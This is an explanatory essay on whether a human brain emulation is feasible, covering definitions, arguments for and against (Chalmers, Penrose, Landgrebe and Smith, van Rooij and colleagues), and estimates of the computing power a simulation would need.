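# Whether a human-level brain simulation is feasible, and whether other forms of machine intelligence make it unnecessary

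## What is a brain emulation, and what is the argument about?

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that copies a brain's workings, down to single neurons or finer, and behaves like the original because its parts do what the original's parts do. Science fiction writers call this "uploading". Nobody has emulated a human brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues), a technical survey of the field, estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. Researchers think a human emulation is probably still a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's May 2026 article *How far are we from a human brain simulation*.

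People also use brain emulation to argue that machines can reach human-level intelligence. A human brain can do mathematics, run a company and raise a child on about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the resting body uses, so matter can be intelligent without using much energy. If engineers never find their own design for a machine that matches people, the argument goes, they can still copy the design that evolution found and then improve the copy.

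### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the nerve cells that carry most of its fast signalling. A typical neuron has a cell body, a tree of branches (dendrites) that receives signals, and a long fibre (the axon) that passes them on. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse of about a millisecond that travels along the axon. Some neurons don't fire spikes. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, which neuroscientists often study because it has only about 300 neurons, motor neurons seem to rely on graded changes in voltage instead.

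Axons meet other neurons at synapses. At most synapses, a spike releases a chemical into a gap some 20 to 30 nanometres wide. The chemical makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire, depending on the type of synapse. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain range from about 100 trillion to 170 trillion, or 1,200 to 2,000 per neuron. But *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Schons, the physician who led the 2025 survey, gives figures that imply 3,000 to 6,000 per neuron.

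Brains also rewire themselves through plasticity, a change in the strength or existence of synapses that underlies learning and memory. Synapses can change within minutes, while axons and dendrites take days or weeks to remodel, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe. A wiring map therefore shows a brain at one moment, and a model whose connections never change could use old memories but not form lasting new ones.

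Neuromodulation is chemical signalling, for example by dopamine or serotonin, that changes how whole groups of neurons respond to their inputs. It need not follow the synapses, so a wiring map can miss it. The worm's genome encodes over 300 neuropeptides (small signalling molecules), about one per neuron, and their effects last from seconds to hours. Brains also contain glial cells, which are not neurons. Researchers do not know how much of this a model has to include.

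### Simulation and emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap from which the field takes its terms, distinguishes a simulation, which mimics a system's outward results, from an emulation, which mimics the internal causes that produce those results, at some chosen level of description. Many people use the two words interchangeably. The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator for an old computer reproduces the machine's processor and memory in software so that old programs run on it. The emulator leaves out the electronics inside the chips because the programs don't depend on them.

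They also give a stricter version. Take a system with a state $x(t)$ at time $t$, an input $I$ and an output $O(t)$:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

Here $f$ is the rule that takes the system from one state to the next, and $g$ is the rule that turns a state into behaviour. A model has its own state $X$ and its own rules $F$ and $G$. It simulates the system if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the system if $F$ is also the same rule as $f$ (up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states). This condition rules out a model whose inner workings are unrelated to the brain's and which matches the brain's outputs only because of its output rule $G$.

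No brain model could meet the strict version for long. Networks of as few as three neurons can be chaotic, so two copies that start in minutely different states will behave more and more differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer test, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An emulation that passes does something the original might well have done, but it shouldn't be expected to predict the original's next sentence.

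Zanichelli and colleagues keep the 2008 distinction and illustrate it with a diary. A large language model (a program that learns from text to predict the next word, like the one behind ChatGPT) trained on a person's entire diary may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. It could be indistinguishable from a true emulation of the writer's brain on every question the diary covers. But if someone asks about a childhood event the diary never mentions, the language model will most likely invent something plausible, because the diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. A true emulation would either retrieve the memory from the structure that stores it or report that there is no such memory.

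It is less clear whether language models in general count as "brain simulators", and Schons has answered both ways. He told the Allen Institute that "in a sense" they are, and in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* he calls them widely successful brain simulations. In *Building Brains on a Computer* he says they are not, because their architecture differs from the brain's. Under the 2008 definition that difference is irrelevant, since a simulation only has to match the outputs. But neuroscientists mostly use "brain simulation" in a narrower sense, for computer models of all or part of a brain, which excludes language models.

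The phrase "at a chosen level" would let almost any network count as an emulation of something if the level were crude enough. The idea of a "minimal brain emulation" addresses this by setting a floor below which a model does not qualify. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online edition of the survey (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), lists five requirements. The table sets them beside the most detailed level on the survey's scale.

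| Property | Minimal brain emulation | Most detailed level on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons included | Nearly all in the brain | Roughly the whole body's |
| Wiring | Accurate connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which, synapse by synapse) | The same |
| Cell types | Some diversity | Many types, possibly including non-neuronal cells |
| Neuron model | At least point neurons (each neuron a single unit that sums its inputs and fires at a threshold) | Compartment models (each neuron in several parts, each with its own voltage) |
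| Timing | Fine enough for spikes | Microseconds or faster |
| Plasticity | No requirement listed | Full growth and pruning of connections |
| Neuromodulation | No requirement listed | Several interacting systems with feedback |

The last two rows matter most for the argument about machine intelligence. A model could pass this minimal test and still be unable to learn anything, so it would not match a person. Schons's own list for a "biologically faithful" emulation is much stricter, adding plasticity, interacting neuromodulators, compartment models and a virtual body. The minimal test also doesn't cover accuracy, which Zanichelli and colleagues treat as a separate quantity that researchers have to measure against a living brain.

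The definition of "whole brain" is also a matter of convention. The full survey sets the threshold at 90% of the neurons, while the online edition sets it at 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. A fruit fly model from 2024 covers about 127,400 of the animal's roughly 140,000 neurons, or 91%, so it counts as whole-brain by the first definition but not the second.

### Recording, mapping and running

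Building an emulation means recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and running a model that combines the two.

Researchers record neural activity in living animals, using electrodes or fluorescent molecules that brighten when a neuron is active. The recordings help fill in what a wiring map leaves out, such as how strongly and how quickly each neuron responds. Researchers later use recordings to test whether the model is accurate. Differently built circuits can produce the same activity, so experimenters also switch chosen neurons on or off and see how the others respond.

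Mapping destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick and image each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Any recording of the same brain's activity has to be made beforehand, and datasets with both activity and structure from one animal are very rare.

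To run the model, researchers write equations for each neuron, connect them according to the map and adjust the model's parameters until its activity resembles the recordings. They can check the model against recordings they held back, or place it in a simulated or robotic body and compare its behaviour with the animal's.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. Schons estimates that a simple digital neuron requires 1 million to 10 million operations per second. At the low figure, simulating one second of activity in a fly's brain, which has 140,000 neurons, takes 140 billion FLOP. A computer that performs 140 billion FLOP/s can do this in one second, which is real time. A computer a tenth as fast needs ten seconds, so it runs at 1/10 of real time. Simulating a full minute takes sixty times as many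 FLOP, but the FLOP/s needed for real time stays the same.

In 2024, a group at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simplified neurons at 1/120 of real time, so the five minutes of brain time it simulated would have taken about ten hours. FLOP/s doesn't account for memory or the time data takes to move between chips, and these can limit simulations of large brains more than processing speed does.

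### The argument in five steps

1. Brains are physical systems, and a computer can reproduce whatever in their workings matters for intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom base this on the physical Church-Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can compute any function that a physical system can compute. To refute the step, someone would have to show that human abilities depend on a process which no computer can reproduce even approximately, or on something that isn't physical at all. The step concerns what a machine could do. Whether it would feel anything is a different question.

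2. Hardware that people can build is able to run the computation. This doesn't follow from the first claim, as Sandberg and Bostrom themselves warn: a process can be computable and still hopelessly expensive. The step fails if the necessary level of detail turns out to be so fine, say the motion of individual molecules, that no feasible machine has the memory, speed or energy for it. Speed belongs in the claim, because a copy that needed a century to get through one conversation would match nobody in practice.

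3. If nobody can design the software, people can copy it from a brain. Behind this lies a hypothesis of Sandberg and Bostrom that copying needs no understanding of the whole. A complete database of the parts, plus the local rules by which they change from moment to moment, would do, much as a scribe can copy a text in a language he can't read. The step would fail if something essential escaped measurement, because it vanishes when the tissue dies or because structure doesn't reveal it. It would also fail if the data always had gaps that only a theory of the brain could fill. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain* puts the weight here as well, on how much of an individual living brain anyone can observe. But a digital twin of one particular person is more than the argument needs. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a "person emulation" from a "mind emulation",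 and for this purpose any working human-level mind would serve.

4. A machine at human level can go beyond it. Its owners could run it faster, make many copies or alter it. Against this would count evidence that ability levels off near the human range, or that extra speed and numbers buy little because experiments, negotiations and elections take as long as they take. There is some tension with the previous step. If people copied a brain without understanding it, they would have little idea how to improve its design, and the gains would have to come from speed and copies, at least to begin with.

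5. A more efficient design may make the copy unnecessary. Schons compares language models to aircraft, which fly on jet engines and a metal frame without feathers or flapping. The survey's own short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), prefers another comparison: AI imitates the brain as glass crystals imitate the sparkle of a diamond. These pull in different directions, since an aircraft really flies and glass never becomes diamond. Which one fits depends on whether the aim is the performance or the thing itself, and the argument here is about performance. Lasting failure would count against the step, if machines of non-biological design stalled short of human ability on problems that only brain-like mechanisms solved, or if they matched people only at a cost that a copied brain would undercut. The earlier steps would survive that. In the other direction, a designed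 machine needs no scan, so it could reach human level even if copying a brain proved impossible. There is also the matter of which comes first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a memo on the forum LessWrong, asks when emulation could arrive relative to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and whether it would make any difference by then.

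## Is there a barrier in principle?

Philosophers have argued for more than sixty years about whether a machine could do everything that a human mind does. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives a short argument that it could, which he calls the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If people emulate it, there will be AI, by which he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human.
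4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers defines a "machine" as a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact lawfully. Every other organ of the body seems to be one, and he sees no reason to exempt the brain. He supports the claim about capacity by arguing that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, so it could in theory simulate all of those in a brain. He uses "before long" to mean within centuries. In 2010 he thought human-level AI was somewhat more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

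Chalmers qualifies his conclusion with the words "absent defeaters". In the paper, a defeater is something that stops intelligent beings from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. If brains turn out to be impossible to emulate, people never had the capacity, and the argument fails. This definition rules out the reading of a critic on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), who had heard Chalmers give a version of the argument as a talk. The critic took the phrase to mean "absent anything that may get in the way", which would leave the conclusion almost empty.

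The claim about capacity packs a good deal into one line. It takes for granted that brain activity is computable (or that any uncomputable part makes no difference to behaviour), that people can copy a brain without understanding the whole, and that they can build the necessary computer. Sandberg and Bostrom list three further assumptions:

- Somewhere between atoms and the whole brain there is a level of detail below which a modeller can stop. They call this scale separation.
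- Scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to simulate them.

- The brain and some of the body suffice, without a model of the entire body.

Chalmers also has an argument that doesn't depend on copying brains. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and faster. Someone could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. But if the argument is right, people should be able to build machine intelligence even if they can't copy brains.

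None of this settles whether such a machine would be conscious. In John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Chalmers disagrees, but he also says his argument doesn't depend on resolving the dispute. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, and a machine that does a brilliant scientist's work will change the world whether or not it feels anything. Consciousness would matter to the argument only if it were nonphysical and affected the brain in a way that no machine could reproduce. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism (the view that consciousness is not physical). He finds little evidence for this strong version of it, though he doesn't think the matter is entirely settled.

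### Gödel's theorem

The best-known attempt to show that thought isn't computable comes from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules that a program could apply. For any consistent formal system $F$ that includes basic arithmetic, there is a sentence $G_F$ that amounts to "$F$ cannot prove this sentence". $F$ can't prove $G_F$, so $G_F$ is true. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961, in a passage quoted in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), that a machine is a formal system in physical form. Every consistent machine that can do arithmetic would then have a sentence that it can't prove but that people can see is true, so no machine could be an adequate model of the mind.

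The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose that $F$ contains every method of proof open to human mathematicians. Mathematicians trust their own methods, so they trust $F$ and can see that $G_F$ is true. But $F$ can't prove $G_F$, which contradicts the assumption. Penrose concluded that mathematical insight isn't computation, and he suggested that the brain relies on a quantum process that no algorithm can reproduce.

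The usual rebuttal is that people can't "see" as much as Lucas and Penrose think. Gödel's reasoning establishes a conditional:

$$\text{if } F \text{ is consistent, then } G_F$$

Any reasonably strong $F$ can prove this conditional, just as a person can. To conclude $G_F$ itself, the person has to know that $F$ is consistent. That is easy enough to believe of a few familiar axioms, but harder to believe of a system that captures everything a mathematician's brain can do, which might have billions of rules that nobody would recognise as their own reasoning. Mathematicians' trust in their methods is also sometimes misplaced. Gottlob Frege built arithmetic on principles that seemed sound to him until Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in 1902. In a 1995 reply to Penrose, Chalmers argued that the problem is the assumption that we know our own reasoning to be sound. On his analysis,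 that assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the mind is a computer.

A program that simulates neurons follows strict rules for the neurons, but the mathematician it simulates can still guess and make mistakes, so the brain model isn't a theorem prover. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but it doesn't prevent a fallible program from asserting a true sentence that it has no proof of, as people do.

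Even if Penrose is right, artificial intelligence could still be possible. Chalmers notes that Penrose regards the brain as mechanical, so engineers could in principle build a device that exploits the same quantum process. But software could not emulate the brain, even on a quantum computer, which can solve some problems much faster than an ordinary computer but can't compute anything that an ordinary one couldn't compute eventually. Penrose therefore has to appeal to physics beyond current quantum theory, and nobody has shown that brains depend on such physics.

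### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, accept that the brain is physical but maintain that human-level AI is impossible. The paper defends their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). The computer scientist Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the book's argument roughly as follows. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software. The brain is a complex system, and nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts one, so nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

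"Complex" has a technical meaning here. Complex systems evolve, never settle into equilibrium and depend on context and on their own history. They are also non-ergodic, which means that an average over many copies of the system doesn't tell anyone what a single copy will do over time. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many gamblers, wealth grows by 5% a round:

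$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05$$

But a single gambler who plays for a long time gets about as many bad rounds as good ones, and so loses about 5% a round:

$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$$

Almost every gambler goes broke while the average gets richer.

Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A learning program looks for the rule that minimises average error on past examples. Theory guarantees similar performance on new examples only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Real life keeps producing situations from outside that distribution, so they conclude that no sample of human behaviour can be adequate.

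But the lack of a guarantee doesn't make failure certain. Brains face the same difficulty, because evolution and upbringing also provide only a limited sample of the past. Landgrebe and Smith say that people still respond adequately to new situations without preparation, and that intelligence is this ability. Since they are materialists, they must think that something physical in the brain makes it possible. A faithful copy of the brain would include that physical basis.

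Their 2026 paper also answers the argument from physics. They object that the principle behind it, a strong version of the physical Church-Turing thesis, is a conjecture and not a theorem. They also claim that nobody can obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions of a complex system, which for a brain would mean the quantum state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles together with its surroundings. But they don't claim that such a system is uncomputable once somebody knows its dynamics. This is a big concession, because it limits the objection to what people can find out, rather than what computers can do. The number of particles matters only if an emulation has to model individual particles. Landgrebe and Smith think that behaviour requires the working of the whole system, and they point to how badly drugs and psychiatric illness disrupt thought. That is good evidence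 that brain chemistry matters, but not that the position of every molecule does.

They add that even an exact simulation of a brain would follow only one path of an unpredictable system and so wouldn't forecast an open environment, but the same is true of a living person. The book contains a related warning that any approximation of a complex system will deviate exponentially from reality. But an emulation only has to do what the original might well have done. It can drift away from the person it copied, as a weather simulation drifts from the real weather, and still think just as well.

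The claim that emulation is the only route looks even weaker. Rapaport places simulation and emulation at opposite ends of a spectrum, and thinks many if not most AI researchers are content with simulation. People also differ in intelligence, so a machine only has to fall within the human range. Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith treat "brain", "neurocognitive system" and "intelligence" as the same thing, when AI research exists partly to find out whether intelligence needs a brain.

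He also asks whether by "cannot" they mean that no method is known today or that no method could ever exist. Rapaport finds that they assert the stronger claim but give evidence for the weaker one. They compare their result to the halting problem, but they offer no proof like Turing's, which showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Instead, they survey existing methods, find them inadequate, and cite the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg as having ruled out the necessary revolution in mathematics. The complex-systems specialists they rely on also disagree with them and call such systems algorithmic.

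Landgrebe and Smith rely more on evidence in the second half of the 2026 paper, where they argue that AI test scores are unreliable. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from a popular coding test, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. They accept that a bad test can't prove their thesis, and that models still make measurable progress on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data. They make a testable prediction that machines will fail on constantly renewed tests made of unseen material.

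### Learning a mind from its behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have a mathematical proof that using machine learning to find a program that behaves like a human is intractable, which means that the time required grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could finish. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so such a program must exist.

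They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that pairs situations with the ways people behave in them. The task is to find a program of limited length for an algorithm $A$ that satisfies this condition:

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \geq \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

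Here $s$ is a situation that takes up to $n$ symbols to describe, $B$ is the set of all behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours that a person might show in $s$. Picking behaviours at random would score $|B_s|/|B|$. The algorithm only has to beat that by $\epsilon(n)$, a margin that may shrink as descriptions get longer, but no faster than one over some fixed power of $n$. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time either. These requirements are very weak, so the result looks very strong.

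The proof works by reduction. It shows that a fast method for Ingenia's task would also solve a second problem, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be hard in 2022. In Hirahara's problem, one is given inputs with yes-or-no labels and must decide whether a short program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, with a promise that one of these is true. A fast learner that worked on any data would solve this problem, because one could train it on the labels and then check whether it did better than a coin toss. Computer scientists think no fast method exists for problems this hard, so they would not expect such a learner to exist either.

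Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traces the mistake to $\mathcal{D}$. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce $\mathcal{D}$ as a description of how people behave, but their proof lets it be any distribution from which a computer can sample quickly. The proof therefore shows that no fast learner works on every distribution, which computer scientists already knew. A learner that is useless on Hirahara's labels might still do well on human behaviour, which is a very particular distribution. For example, chess players mostly make legal moves, and the images people see have a lot of structure that a learner can exploit.

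Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. The mathematics still works, so the proof would show that no program can learn to label those photographs, yet neural networks learned to do so in 2012. The same proof would also show that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Repairing the proof would take a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. One could instead look for some part of human behaviour that is impossible to learn. For instance, people can encrypt messages with pen and paper, and no learner could predict the results without the secret key. But hardly anyone would say that a machine falls short of human intelligence because it can't guess a secret key. A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive biases, which are a learner's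 built-in preferences for some solutions over others. Image-recognition networks learn quickly partly because their design suits natural images, and another design might suit human behaviour. Guerzhoy shows only that nobody has proved that machines can't learn human-level intelligence efficiently, and doesn't claim to have proved that they can.

Some of the public claims go further than the theorem could support, even if it were sound. In ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*, Guest says that we would run out of natural resources long before getting close. But the theorem is about how difficulty grows in the worst case, so it doesn't show how many resources it would take to learn from actual human data.

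The theorem has even less bearing on copying a brain, because Ingenia sees only situations and behaviour, while the builders of an emulation look inside the system that produces the behaviour. An example from Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence shows how much difference that makes. Turing had set up a small program on the Manchester computer, using just 1,000 units of storage, that replied to one sixteen-digit number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number, and he doubted that a thousand years would be enough.

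Later writers have called this Turing's Wager and applied it to the brain, arguing that if nobody can work out a tiny program from its behaviour, nobody will work out a brain. Turing was instead answering people who think that human behaviour follows no laws. His program followed exact laws even though no observer would find them.

The wager also depends on nobody opening the machine. An engineer who could read its storage could copy the whole program to another computer without working out what it did. Brains are much harder to read, partly because a scan of dead tissue may not show some of what matters, such as how strongly a neuron responds. But looking inside replaces one hopeless guess about the whole system with many smaller measurements, such as how a given type of neuron responds to a given input. Turing's problem then applies to the single cell, because nobody has the full specification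 of a neuron.

### Does a brain have a software level?

An essay in The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, addresses the problem of the neuron's specification by comparing the brain with a computer. A web browser is written in a programming language, which the computer translates into processor instructions. Logic gates made of transistors carry out those instructions. Engineers can explain each level without mentioning the others, and the same browser runs on very different chips, because they designed computers that way. Nobody designed the brain, and the author doubts that it has a level at which someone could separate the mind's program from the hardware. Changes in thinking alter the brain's tissue, and vice versa.

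The author sees the history of AI as a retreat down these levels. Researchers in the 1950s looked for the mind's program in the rules of reasoning. Their successors turned to general learning techniques, and some people then turned to copying neurons. If neurons don't work either, the search may have to continue down to elementary particles. Part of this history is out of date, because language models built with general learning techniques now routinely understand children's stories, which the essay gave as an example of what computers still couldn't do. But the worry about neurons doesn't depend on that example. A companion post from 2009, also in The New Atlantis, raises the question of which physical properties of the brain a complete simulation could leave out, and nobody can answer it yet.

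Still, a physical copy doesn't need a separate software level. A physicist who commented on the post asked whether a jet engine is a Turing machine, and whether a computer can simulate one. Nobody designed the air in a jet engine to have separate levels, but engineers can simulate it without tracking individual molecules because pressure, temperature and velocity are nearly all they need to know. The post's author replied that simulating a mind remained an open question, partly because quantum events may be random. But randomness needn't prevent a simulation, because a program can draw random numbers with the right frequencies and so do something the brain might equally well have done.

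A brain simulation does need scale separation, the assumption that a modeller can stop at some level of detail. The New Atlantis essay raises the concern that small errors would add up, and asks what would happen to a computer whose processor was right only 99.9% of the time. It would probably crash, but a brain copes with far worse, since it keeps working even though its neurons are noisy and some of them die. The essay also accepts that the mind survives the constant replacement of the brain's particles, which suggests that it doesn't depend on every detail of them. Errors that all push in the same direction are more dangerous than random ones. For example, a slightly wrong rule for how synapses change could gradually erase a simulated brain's memories.

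Even if there were no level of detail at which a modeller could safely stop, a copy of every particle would still work in principle. The essay's author allows that duplicating the mind at a very low level "may indeed prove possible", but objects that people who made a mind this way wouldn't understand it, and so couldn't control it, improve it or apply it to anything useful. The claim about usefulness seems wrong, because a copy of a good engineer could do engineering even if nobody knew how its brain worked. The claim about improvement is more reasonable. Chalmers agrees that better copying alone won't produce more intelligence, though he thinks copies might speed up the search for a method that does.

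### Possible in principle and possible at a price

An exact simulation of every particle in a brain is computable, and so possible in principle, but no ordinary computer will ever run it. Quantum mechanics assigns a number to every combination of states that a group of particles can be in, so an ordinary computer that stores the full quantum state of $n$ particles with two states each has to hold $2^n$ numbers. For 300 particles that is about $10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and a brain has $10^{26}$ particles by Landgrebe and Smith's count. A quantum computer would avoid this memory problem, but it would need roughly as many working parts as the brain has particles. At the other extreme of detail, researchers have already run networks of 86 billion very simple neurons, though slowly and without the wiring of a real brain.

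The paper by van Rooij and colleagues includes a line from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who observed that flying pigs are possible in principle too. The point is fair, whatever is wrong with their theorem. Chalmers addresses it in a footnote. He says a shortage of resources could count as an unfavourable circumstance that keeps people from using a capacity they have, or as a sign that they never had the capacity. His argument survives in the first case, where the shortage is a defeater, but in the second his premise about capacity is false. He adds that the choice won't matter much for his purposes, but it matters a great deal for whether anyone will ever build an emulation. Answering that question requires knowing what level of detail a working copy needs, and how much computing power, memory and energy a simulation at that level would use.

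## How much computing power does a simulated human brain need?

The computing power needed to simulate a human brain depends mostly on how much biological detail a working copy needs, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gives a range of $10^{15}$ to $10^{30}$ FLOP/s for running one in real time. Today's fastest supercomputers perform a few times $10^{18}$ FLOP/s. A machine that existed in 2008 was already fast enough for the lowest estimate, but today's best is several hundred billion times too slow for the highest.

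The range is so wide because each finer level of detail has many more things to track. The roadmap's lowest figure is for a model whose smallest units are groups of neurons. Modelling every neuron and its spikes takes about $10^{18}$ FLOP/s, and dividing each neuron into compartments takes about $10^{22}$. Tracking the movement of protein complexes inside the cells takes $10^{30}$. Estimates of the memory required vary almost as much, from $5 \times 10^{15}$ bits (about 600 terabytes) to more than $10^{28}$.

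Researchers don't expect to simulate a brain atom by atom. Programs that track individual atoms usually simulate picoseconds or nanoseconds of activity, or a few microseconds on the best hardware, but the ion channels in a neuron's membrane often take milliseconds to open and close. Zanichelli and colleagues think it is unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way long enough to be useful. They expect atomic simulations to help indirectly, by supplying numbers for coarser models.

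### The cost of one neuron

The simplest spiking model in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, a point neuron with a single equation:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t)$$

Here $V$ is the voltage across the membrane, $I$ is the incoming current, $R$ is the membrane's resistance, and $\tau$ sets how quickly the voltage leaks back to its resting value $V_{\text{rest}}$. When $V$ reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage. A digital computer can't follow the voltage continuously, so it recalculates $V$ at small time steps, typically of 0.1 milliseconds.

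More realistic models have more equations. The table gives the costs that Zanichelli and colleagues collected from earlier comparisons.

| Neuron model | What it tracks | FLOP per millisecond |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | One voltage | 4 to 40 |
| Izhikevich | Voltage and a recovery variable, which together reproduce bursts and other firing patterns | 10 to 40 with coarse steps, hundreds or thousands with fine ones |
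| Hodgkin-Huxley | Voltage and the opening and closing of sodium and potassium channels | A few hundred to well over 1,000 |
| Compartment model | Usually the Hodgkin-Huxley equations for each part of the cell | The cost of one compartment times their number |

The choice of neuron model makes a big difference even for an insect. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) estimates that emulating a fruit fly's brain takes $10^9$ FLOP/s and a honeybee's $10^{10}$, but those figures ignore any computation inside each neuron. The paper calls integrate-and-fire neurons almost certainly too simple. Schons's low estimate for the fly is $1.4 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP/s, 140 times the paper's.

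### Counting the operations

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate how much computing power two example models need. The less demanding model uses integrate-and-fire neurons, with synapses whose effect rises and fades after each spike. The other uses Hodgkin-Huxley neurons with five compartments, and the strength of its synapses depends on recent spikes. After a burst of spikes, for example, a synapse may have less transmitter left to release, so the next spike has a weaker effect.

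*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the LessWrong memo, takes the cost of the second model from the survey's data files. Updating one of its synapses takes about 8 operations. With 170 trillion synapses and 10,000 updates per second, the total is:

$$1.7 \times 10^{14} \times 10^{4} \times 8 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP/s}$$

On the survey's website, Zanichelli and colleagues give a rounder figure of about $10^{19}$ for a human brain and 5 to 10 × $10^{15}$ for a mouse's. All of these figures are for copying the brain's parts, whereas Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is for matching what the brain can do, by any method.

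Multiplying the computation per neuron by the number of neurons gives a much lower total. At 4 million FLOP/s each, which is generous for a five-compartment neuron, 86 billion neurons need only $3.4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, about a fortieth of the memo's figure. Neither the time step nor uncertainty about the number of synapses explains the gap. The memo uses the same 0.1-millisecond step for neurons and synapses, and lowering the synapse count from 170 trillion to 100 trillion reduces its figure by less than half.

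The lower total is low because it leaves out the synapses. In the memo, a five-compartment neuron needs 3.45 million FLOP/s and each synapse needs 80,000. A neuron has about 2,000 synapses, which together need about 160 million FLOP/s, or 98% of the combined total for a neuron and its synapses. The survey's figure for the mouse must include synapses too, because it works out to 70 to 140 million FLOP/s per neuron.

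This also means that simpler neurons save very little computing power. Even if each synapse needed just one operation per step, the synapses would take $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP/s, more than five times as much as all the five-compartment neurons. But much more complicated neurons, with 200 compartments instead of five, would need about as much computing power as the synapses do now.

Neither of the survey's models includes neuromodulation, glial cells or long-term plasticity. The memo estimates that long-term plasticity would roughly double the arithmetic, or multiply it by about five if the model has to track calcium in each synapse closely. None of these totals includes the computation needed to fit the model to recordings before it runs. Zanichelli and colleagues think fitting could take a lot of computation, but they found too little evidence to estimate how much.

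### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

Most of those synapse updates are unnecessary. If a neuron fires once a second, a program with 0.1-millisecond steps updates each of its outgoing synapses 10,000 times for every spike. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Between spikes, the synapse's variables return towards their resting values at a known exponential rate, so the program can work out the total change since the last spike in a single calculation.

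Each such event takes about 100 operations, by the memo's estimate. At one spike a second, a synapse requires 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, and all 170 trillion together require $1.7 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP/s. The neurons still need regular updates because their voltages change continuously, and these updates take $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, as before. The total is therefore about $3.2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s, close to the figure for the neurons alone.

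Zanichelli and colleagues say that event-driven synapses reduce the total computation by several orders of magnitude, even in their more complex model. The memo's figures support a reduction of at most about 47-fold, because the computation for the neurons themselves remains. The memo's author expects a factor of 10 to 50 in practice. The actual saving depends on how much time the computer spends managing events and sending them between chips, but the published tests the memo relies on used a single chip. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that the advantage shrinks when neurons fire often and have many connections.

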